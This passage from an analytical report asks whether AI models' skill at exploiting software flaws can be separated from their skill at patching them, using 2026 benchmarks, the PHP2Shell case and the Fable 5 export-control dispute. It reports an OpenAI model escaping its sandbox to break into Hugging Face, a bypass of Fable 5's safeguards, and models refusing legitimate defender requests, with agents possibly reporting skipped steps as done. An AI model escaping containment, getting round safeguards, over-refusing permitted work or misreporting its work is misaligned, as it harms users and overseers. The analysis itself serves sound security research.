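Suppose it takes k minutes to rank a finding and m minutes to fix it and review the fix, and that a share q of the findings would rank high enough to fix. Ranking first takes k + qm minutes per finding, and fixing everything takes m. Fixing everything is therefore quicker when

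m < k + qm.

As a hypothetical example, if ranking a finding takes 30 minutes, fixing one takes 45, and 20% rank high enough to be fixed, then ranking first takes an average of 39 minutes per finding, compared with 45 for fixing everything. If AI cuts the time for a fix to 30 minutes, ranking first takes 36 minutes, so fixing everything is quicker. But if AI also cuts ranking to five minutes, for example by writing exploits automatically, ranking first takes only 11. Whether defenders need exploits to set priorities therefore depends partly on whether AI speeds up ranking or fixing more.

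At present, writing the patch is only part of the work. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The report that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability it warned about, so a maintainer who accepted every patch unread would have made curl less secure.

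Reviewing the patches is also slow, as Zhang and colleagues' experts found, and some patches would still introduce new flaws. Li and Paxson found that about 5% of patches written by people did so. At that rate, fixing all 41 real problems in curl's batch would remove five low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs but add about two new flaws. That may still be worthwhile, but it becomes less so as the bugs get more trivial.

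Labelling a finding a "vulnerability" creates more work, because it then needs a CVE number and an advisory, and the project's users have to respond to it. curl's maintainers avoid much of this work by treating trivial findings as ordinary bugs, which they can fix quickly. Stenberg mentions a little over 200 bug fixes in about three weeks in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts, but 11 of the problems from the November batch were still waiting when he wrote about it.

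Companies that fix their own code have moved faster than volunteers. Anthropic's May update reports that customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says much of the difference is because companies don't have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It also says that its public models are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. The patch count doesn't show how many of the flaws were dangerous, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a scanner must also be a strong attacker to help defenders much.

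Discovery alone also helps a defender more than an attacker, at least for memory flaws. A defender can use a reproducer to write a patch, while an attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit. This advantage nearly disappears for simple web flaws such as the one in Ghost.

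## Whether the skill of attacking can be separated from the skill of fixing

With a memory flaw, a defender who has a reproducer is ahead of an attacker only as long as exploits are harder to write than reproducers. For AI models, that depends on whether finding, reproducing, exploiting and chaining flaws are separate skills or one skill applied to harder and harder tasks. Claim (4), that checking a patch takes the general skill of attacking, depends on this too. If the skills are separate, developers could give everyone a model that finds and fixes flaws but can't write exploits. If they are one skill, any model good enough to fix difficult flaws will eventually be able to exploit them.

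### The case for teaching AI agents to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders must build agents that can attack. Their argument starts from the scarce expert labour needed to write an exploit, which has led criminals either to concentrate on a few valuable targets or to run crude automated attacks against thousands. Small companies and little-used programs rarely faced an attack designed for them, because designing one wasn't worth the work.

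An attack pays if pV > c, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what a success brings in and c is the cost of an attempt. For illustration, suppose a success brings in $2,000. If each attempt takes $1,000 of skilled work, the attacker needs to succeed half the time to break even. If an AI agent makes the attempt for $5, one success in 400 is enough. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't have to be an expert hacker to be dangerous.

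They then review how developers try to keep criminals from using their models. Removing attack code from the training data doesn't help much, because a model that reasons well about programs can devise attacks it wasn't trained on. Developers can also filter a model's answers, adjust its internal workings or train it to refuse, but these measures work poorly on long tasks in which each step looks harmless. Restricting who may use a model works only until someone releases a comparable one for download, and people who run their own copy can retrain it to drop the refusals.

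The paper makes three proposals. Researchers should build benchmarks that cover every stage of attack and defence, including chaining, which benchmarks at the time left out. They should use reinforcement learning to train agents to attack, since an exploit's success is easy to score. They should also keep these agents inside isolated, closely monitored test networks, and use what the agents find there to train "defensive-only" agents. The defensive agents would detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and anyone would be allowed to use them.

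Zhuo and colleagues answer the objection that attackers may find AI too unreliable by arguing that criminals have often adopted unreliable tools once they were cheap. They also respond to the objection that AI progress may stall, saying it would be risky to plan on this, and progress did not stall. Their paper allowed that agents might not routinely discover zero-days, but two months later Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that Anthropic's new model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

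The argument gives good reasons to think that attackers will have the skill, but it doesn't follow that defenders need it too. A company can also lower p by installing patches faster, without attacking anything. Zhuo and colleagues don't compare defenders who have attacking agents with defenders who spend the same money on something else.

Their third proposal also assumes that an agent can learn to repair without learning to attack. If a defensive-only agent has merely learned to refuse, the paper's own objection applies, because someone could retrain it. If it lacks the ability to attack, it may be unable to search its own patches for bypasses, and would have to rely on reproducers that an attacking agent made earlier, without seeing the patch.

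### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic used the model to look for flaws in Firefox and reported 112 bugs to Mozilla, the browser's developer, all of which were real. Anthropic then asked the same model to turn these bugs into exploits. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

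Even those two exploits would not have worked against an ordinary user, because the test ran without the browser's sandbox. *Firefox 147* describes the benchmark that Anthropic later made from this work, in which the model receives 50 categories of crash and a stand-alone copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine. A success therefore corresponds to the first link of an exploit chain.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. It produced working exploits 181 times, up from two, and gained control of the processor's registers in 29 more attempts, which is a major step towards an exploit. The 181 successes can't all be different flaws, since there were only 50 categories to start from, but the increase is still very large.

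The skills also grew unevenly in a broader test. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, more than twice as many as either of the other models, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also took complete control of ten programs (level 5), which neither of the others did.

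Mythos Preview also wrote working exploits with the normal defences switched on. One browser exploit linked four flaws and escaped two sandbox layers. On Linux, it built nearly a dozen exploits that each linked two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Searching was cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

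Some of the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them remained. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. It also found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not write a working exploit for it. Meanwhile, the number of flaws it found kept growing. According to The Decoder, it found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, out of 423 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's breakdown. Only 41 of the 423 came from outside reports.

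### One skill or several

Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that the same improvements made the model better at patching. This suggests that exploiting and patching depend on one underlying skill. The model improved much more at exploiting than at finding, but simple arithmetic can produce that difference even if one skill underlies both.

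Suppose making a reproducer takes one difficult step, writing an exploit takes five, and a model completes each step with probability s. The model then makes a reproducer with probability s and an exploit with probability s⁵.

| Chance of success at each step | Reproducer | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

The model in the first row looks like a safe bug finder. The model in the second row is only twice as reliable at each step, but it completes about 32 times as many exploits. These numbers are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry a step that failed. But they show that a wide gap between finding and exploiting bugs doesn't prove that the two are separate skills, and that the gap can close within one generation of models.

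Some evidence also suggests that the skills are partly separate. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in finding zero-days and building exploit chains. It outperforms the ordinary Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, so special training can improve exploit writing beyond what general ability provides. A developer could leave that training out, but this may only delay the skill, since Mythos Preview became a strong exploit writer without it.

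Limiting the skills separately would require the opposite result, a model that has lost the ability to exploit flaws but still repairs them as well as before. This is conceivable, because getting past address space layout randomization takes knowledge that is of no use for adding a missing length check to the picture viewer. But both jobs require working out how data from a file moves through a program, and a model that lost this ability would be bad at both. None of the results from Anthropic or OpenAI shows that a developer can remove one skill and keep the other.

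### Scores for each stage

Benchmark scores for the different stages are easy to misread, because the choice of benchmark affected them at least as much as the stage did. Zhuo and colleagues collected the best scores as of early 2026. Agents could make reproducers for 28.9% of the flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym, and patch 22.3% of those in SEC-bench. These similar scores don't show that reproducing and patching were about equally hard, since patching scores went as high as 78.8% on a benchmark of ordinary programming bugs. Scores for writing attacks ranged from 0.2% to 54.5%, and for detecting flaws from 12.9% to 77.8%.

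A fairer comparison follows the same model through several stages on the same flaws. ExploitBench does this for 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and an automatic scorer records how far it gets, from triggering the flaw to running its own code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Models older than Opus 4.6 got no further. Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably escape V8's internal sandbox, and it ran its own code on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model ran its own code under the same conditions, though one did so on two flaws with the help of its own private software.

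ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software. The model starts with a reproducer and has two hours to turn it into an exploit. The main test ran without the protections that researchers could toggle, such as the V8 sandbox and Linux's memory randomization.

| Test | What the model starts with | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Known crashes | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits |
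| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | Vulnerable program and patch | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym (898 flaws) | Reproducer and description | 15 | 157 |

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about 17% of the flaws for which it had a reproducer. A longer time limit might have narrowed this wide gap between reproducing and exploiting. Mythos Preview broke in 69 more times by exploiting a different flaw from the one in its instructions. A model writing an exploit for one flaw may find another flaw along the way, which makes it hard to permit one activity and forbid the other.

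The gap is much smaller for software that takes fewer steps to exploit. Cheng and colleagues also had models attack copies of 12 smart contracts that criminals had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated funds, and the next-best model stole about $20 million.

These figures date from May, and the best models have improved since. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, from August, beats two of the company's earlier models on ExploitGym. On the browser-engine benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, comes within two percentage points of Mythos Preview. Models have not become clearly better at patching than at exploiting. In Shen and colleagues' strictest test, the best agents repaired fewer than 60% of a set of unusually hard flaws.

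### PHP2Shell

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix at once.

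According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*, a PHP developer noticed in 2024 the underlying problem, which arises when PHP runs out of memory. But nobody knew how an attacker could use it, and other work took priority. The possible fixes also risked breaking existing programs, and the developers couldn't agree on one.

The security company Calif began an audit of PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026. It reported the first flaw on 11 August, and OpenAI's own researchers identified the same cause that day. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* reports that Calif sent the PHP developers a demonstration attack on 14 August, and that they confirmed the next day that it worked. Another security company, Wiz, found the flaw independently on 19 August, using both Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

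In this case, AI helped more with exploiting than with finding. Wiz says the flaws were decades old, and that showing how to exploit them took a chain of steps at the edge of what people could manage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* objects that without AI the flaws might never have been exploitable and so were effectively harmless, which would mean the defenders created the danger they then had to remove. But someone with worse intentions could probably have found the same attack before long, because Wiz found the problem independently only eight days after Calif had reported it, and Calif's researcher said he had used only tools available to others.

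The exploit turned a problem that had waited for two years into the project's top priority. The repair still took ten weeks from Calif's report to the release, partly because it required major changes to PHP's core. During that time Wiz and OpenAI reported more ways to attack, so a quick patch against Calif's first demonstration might well have been incomplete. The search for other attacks helped the developers here, as it did in the P2Patch experiments.

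People also contributed much of the skill. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the consultant Daniel Card said that a person, building on a similar bug from 2004, decided where the AI should look. This may explain why OpenAI's own tests had been less alarming. In June, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), Sol could find flaws and parts of exploits but couldn't complete an attack by itself, and the outside evaluator Irregular saw similar limits.

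The type of target also matters. In July, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber told the Ultra version of Sol to look for a way to take over WordPress, a widely used publishing system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the model found two flaws and built a complete exploit chain in just over ten hours, for about $25. The flaws were in the application's logic and database queries, so the chain did not have to defeat any memory protections.

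### From a working exploit to a widespread attack

Three weeks after the PHP patch, attackers had made millions of attempts, but ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attackers need to know how the particular server's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is hard to learn from outside without crashing the program. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar (*AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*) that most of the exploits in circulation didn't work reliably on real systems. AI had written many of them for people who didn't know enough to correct them.

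Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that real attackers ran code on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers had set up in ways that made the attack easier. It also quotes a security specialist who warns that confirmed break-ins often become known only weeks or months later.

In *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron tested whether AI could get past the remaining obstacle. It gave five models an exploit that already worked on one server and asked them to adapt it to another, which ran the software behind Wikipedia.

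| Model | Open to download | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Yes | Worked only on a local copy | More than 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | Failed | More than 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Failed | More than 18 h | $120 |

Hacktron suggests that this difference may have held back attacks on PHP, since most criminals can freely use only the open models. Its other explanation is that stolen data is hard to turn into money and crime can lead to prison. The table shows one result per model on one target, so a second run could come out differently. Still, GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the browser-engine benchmark but failed here against a server it couldn't inspect. Exploiting a program in a laboratory is evidently a different task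 from exploiting a stranger's server, and a laboratory benchmark can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### What a gap would permit

If defenders used a model that could find, reproduce and patch flaws but not exploit them, they would lose little when checking patches for memory errors. A bypass only has to break the rule, so a model that can find flaws and make reproducers can also search a patch for bypasses. Claim (4) is therefore too broad. Defenders need the part of an attacker's skill that finds inputs the programmer overlooked, but not the part that turns a memory error into control of the machine.

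Defenders using a model that can't write exploits would lose some information about which flaws are urgent. Mythos Preview found a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system that looked unexploitable from the source code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. When the model tried to exploit it anyway, it found that the protection didn't cover that piece of code, and an attacker anywhere on the internet could take over the server. A model without the skill of exploiting might have given that flaw a low priority.

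No model could, even in principle, be able to reproduce path traversals, injections and many other web flaws but unable to exploit them, because a reproducer for these flaws is already most of an exploit. Blocking the exploits would also deprive defenders of the tests they need.

Defenders could also divide the work so that only some of them need the full skill. OpenAI's plan for handling critical flaws, which it drew up after PHP2Shell, has powerful models search each patch for bypasses and related flaws before release. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) explains that other organisations then receive what their job requires, from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit. A hosting company could test its defences with that exploit without being able to write one. This arrangement works for a few flaws in very important software, but the maintainers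 of thousands of smaller projects have nobody to search their patches for them.

In any case, the gap in ability is closing, and in the most advanced models it shrank greatly between February and April 2026. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. The browser-engine scores suggest that open models are on track to meet that prediction, although Hacktron's test suggests that they still lag on the hardest work. Defenders can use that lag to install patches, but it will probably last only months.

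For the models they host themselves, developers now rely mainly on refusals. On OpenAI's internal test of requests for exploit chains and similar work, the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Sol's record on PHP and WordPress shows that most of this difference comes from the standard model's refusals, and much less from limits on its ability. Such refusals can prevent most of OpenAI's customers from getting exploits while still letting them get good patches, but they have no effect on a model that an attacker has downloaded and retrained.

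## Who may use AI to write exploits: the 2026 dispute over access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against dangerous security work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and on 12 June the US Commerce Department put both models under export controls.

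From then on, foreign nationals needed a licence to use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

### What the bypass had released

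In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Administration officials took this much more seriously than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports their view that the bypass had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If they were right, anyone with a Fable account could have produced expert-level exploits.

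The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in its talks about the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused, and that when officials first called, they gave no details and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

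Anthropic then tested whether other models could match the results. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and few outsiders had seen the Amazon report. The test covers only the answers in that report, so it doesn't show what the same bypass would have produced against harder targets, although Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

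In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the government's technical evaluations behind the order and whether other models sold to the public had the same ability.

### Moussouris's argument

Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing flaws. Anthropic showed her the Amazon report privately and asked for her opinion. She describes its end product as scripts that test patches. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that no developer could remove this ability without weakening the model for defence. Her argument has three premises, of which she leaves the second mostly implicit:

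1. Defenders need a model that can fix flawed code, explain why the fix matters and write tests that confirm it works.
2. A test that confirms a fix has to trigger the flaw on the unpatched program, so it resembles an exploit.
3. A developer who stops a model from writing such tests therefore makes it worse at repair.

The first premise is nearly right, although a proof or a careful review can sometimes replace the test.

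The second premise holds more for some flaws than for others. The archive that tests the plexus-utils patch is already the attack, while the file that tests the picture viewer's patch is still a long way from an exploit.

The third premise follows for reproducers but not for everything an attacker does. A developer could let a model trigger a memory error but have it refuse to go further, provided the safeguard can distinguish a reproducer from an exploit.

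Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so Moussouris was wrong if she meant that nothing could block it. But Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and gives no figure for the increase.

When a request triggers the classifier, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so the block does little to hinder an attacker, while a defender may get a weaker patch. Moussouris made this complaint after the relaunch, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

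### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 40 security leaders had signed it by the evening of 14 June, and nearly 150 within days. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability.

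The signatories also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. This is hard to reconcile with their first point, because if other models are about as good, defenders could have switched to one of them and lost little. The two complaints are compatible only if Fable 5's lead over other models was larger in other tasks, such as writing patches, than in the one that had alarmed the government. The government had the opposite problem, because the order could deprive attackers of a capability only if other models lacked it, and in that case defenders couldn't get it elsewhere either.

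Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that the officials were alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack chain. Other developers weren't far behind, even on attack chains. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a multi-step simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

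### Which claims each side needs

Moussouris and the signatories can defend Fable 5 using only claim (1), that testing a patch requires a reproducer. They don't need claim (2), that verification requires a working exploit, or claim (3), that it requires an exploit chain. Claim (1) is true of any test that runs the program, so this part of their case is strong.

They also asked the government to restore Mythos 5, but claim (1) isn't enough to support that request. Mythos 5 differs from Fable 5 in doing the work that Fable's safeguards block, above all writing exploits and chains. The better argument for giving defenders this ability is that it helps them decide what to fix first. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, used Mythos on its own code to join minor bugs together and test whether anyone could exploit them, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's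 powerful Fable model*. Testing of this kind doesn't show that a patch works, however.

The government could accept claim (1), but its case depended on the bypass giving people exploit writing or chaining that they couldn't get elsewhere. The public evidence is against this. In its tests, Anthropic found nothing unique in the report, and the officials who believed otherwise published no examples. Suspicion that a foreign group had gained access to Mythos would have been a better reason to control Mythos than to control Fable.

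Claim (4), about the general skill of attacking, matters most to the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's decision to split one model into two products is based on the assumption that checking a patch takes only part of that skill.

### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. "Dual-use" work is work that both attackers and defenders do.

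| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's safeguards should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
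| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified flaws, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the low-risk category as a "safety margin". Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only fairly harmless work. Anthropic says the June bypass was such a case. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

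The examples don't include the test Moussouris had in mind, a script that triggers a known flaw to check the fix. Fixing a known flaw is benign and developing an exploit is high-risk, but this script could count as either. A sensible classifier could allow it for the picture viewer. For plexus-utils, the same script belongs in both categories, and a classifier given only the request can't reliably decide whether to allow it.

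The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses runs from 0 to 4, and a bypass scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. A bypass that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would score 0 today. The Amazon finding would also have scored 0 if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, together with partners that include Amazon.

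### Tiers for verified users

A penetration tester and a thief can make the same request, so the laboratories now also consider who is asking. Each runs a programme that relaxes some safeguards for approved users.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work on flaws and patches | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Triage and validation of flaws | Not included |
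| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Included | Included |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users | Included | Included, with the highest-risk techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, patch validation | Almost always refused |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Included | Exploit validation and development |
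| Google, Fairwind Program | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure, software maintainers | Finding and patching flaws | No published rule |

OpenAI's division between Blue and Red access comes closest to the distinction between claims (1) and (2). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists patch validation under Blue and exploit validation under Red, and recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue users get GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen requests, but the model itself still refuses some work. Red users get models specially trained for security research.

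OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for exploit chains, ways around logins and similar advanced work.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Approval for Blue makes almost no difference on this test, but the test doesn't measure how useful Blue is for checking patches. One of the sample requests, for instance, is for a program that gets past a Mac's password store to read a browser's cookies. OpenAI gives no matching figure for requests to reproduce a flaw or test a fix, which would be better evidence of whether Blue users can do the work the tier is for. The 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber shows that even approved attack specialists used to be refused often.

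Google tried to favour defenders through training as well as access. It first offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July to governments and trusted partners, and TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no criteria for choosing them. The model's successor came in September with the Fairwind Program, which takes applications. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says the company prioritised fixing flaws over abilities such as exploitation. Google's Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from the new model as from the best commercial models.

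Google put patches first, but its model can still write exploits. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) reports that the July version found a memory error in one of Google's own services and then wrote an exploit that worked every time, despite address space layout randomization and another standard protection. This is further evidence that defensive and offensive skills are hard to separate by training, and it explains why Google limits access to a model it built for defence.

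### What refusals cost defenders

The best figures on refusals come from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that the students had made to AI models. The models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague answers that left out useful detail.

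| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

A person can reword a refused request, but an automated agent may stop, or skip the step and report that it has finished. If refusals were independent, an agent making one request each for malware analysis, incident response and hardening would get all three answered about 30% of the time at these rates.

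*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that models refused 30.5% of students' requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. These rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words and that those requests account for roughly one refusal in eight, although the paper describes vocabulary as the strongest signal in the data. It also found that these words, even combined with claims of authorisation, predicted refusals little better than chance, whereas a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning predicted them well. The models were evidently reacting to how closely a request resembled an attack, regardless of its wording.

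The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the contest or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the claim of permission from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is better evidence than the raw comparison that the claim itself caused refusals.

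Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the eight task categories was patch verification. The study also didn't measure whether a refusal led to a successful attack or only delayed a student by a minute.

More recent cases suggest the problem has continued. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that Hugging Face's main cloud model then refused to help analyse the break-in. The responders lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model. Popa and Flynn couldn't compare how well their model and newer rivals scanned changes to Chrome's code, because every competing version after Claude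 Opus 4.6 refused the task.

### The case for wide access

Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers could already break into most organisations before AI. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding them back, he writes, the new models should have caused a visible surge in break-ins, and none had appeared. He says defenders have far more work than people to do it. He wants as many defenders as possible, including students and hobbyists, to have the best models, because nobody knows who will work out how to get reliable defensive work from them.

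Saxe wrote in June, before PHP2Shell, and a surge could come later as criminals learn to use the tools. His argument also supports wide access to models that write and check patches more than to models that write exploits. If defenders mainly lack the time to fix known vulnerabilities, exploits help them less than patches do, except when an exploit shows which repair is urgent.

He and Moussouris both appeal to history. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so web browsers shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could break. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they covered ordinary reports of flaws. Moussouris was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions. These cases show that officials can easily write rules that restrict defenders by accident.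 They are weaker evidence that any limit on exploit writing must fail, because encryption, unlike an exploit, directly protects its user.

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". Attackers avoid it because they can download a model that rarely refuses or strip the refusals out of another. Talos advises defenders to count how often their models refuse, and to keep a second model that they control and automatically send it whatever the first one refuses. This setup would have helped Hugging Face sooner. But the second model will usually be a downloadable one, and these still lag behind frontier models on the hardest work, so the backup may not be good enough for the tasks where defenders would benefit most from a frontier model.

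### The case for restriction

Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, so a model will make mistakes whether it believes such claims or treats them as suspicious. Talos has evidence for this side too. Its analysts studied real requests from criminals and found that models often complied with people who only claimed to have permission, according to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*. The 2024 models had made the opposite mistake and distrusted honest students. Campbell and colleagues want developers to establish authorisation outside the text of the request, which is roughly what the verification programmes do.

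Verifying users doesn't stop their access from leaking. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Exploits can leak too, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it on every unpatched machine it fits. In Hacktron's test on PHP, a strong model adapted a working exploit to a new server in a few hours. A leaked reproducer for a memory flaw is less useful to an attacker than a working exploit.

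A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Let a be the share of people asking for an exploit who are attackers, and u the share of those attackers who couldn't get a similar exploit elsewhere. Let h be the harm that such an exploit does in an attacker's hands, and b the benefit it gives a defender beyond what a reproducer would give. Refusing everyone does more good than harm if

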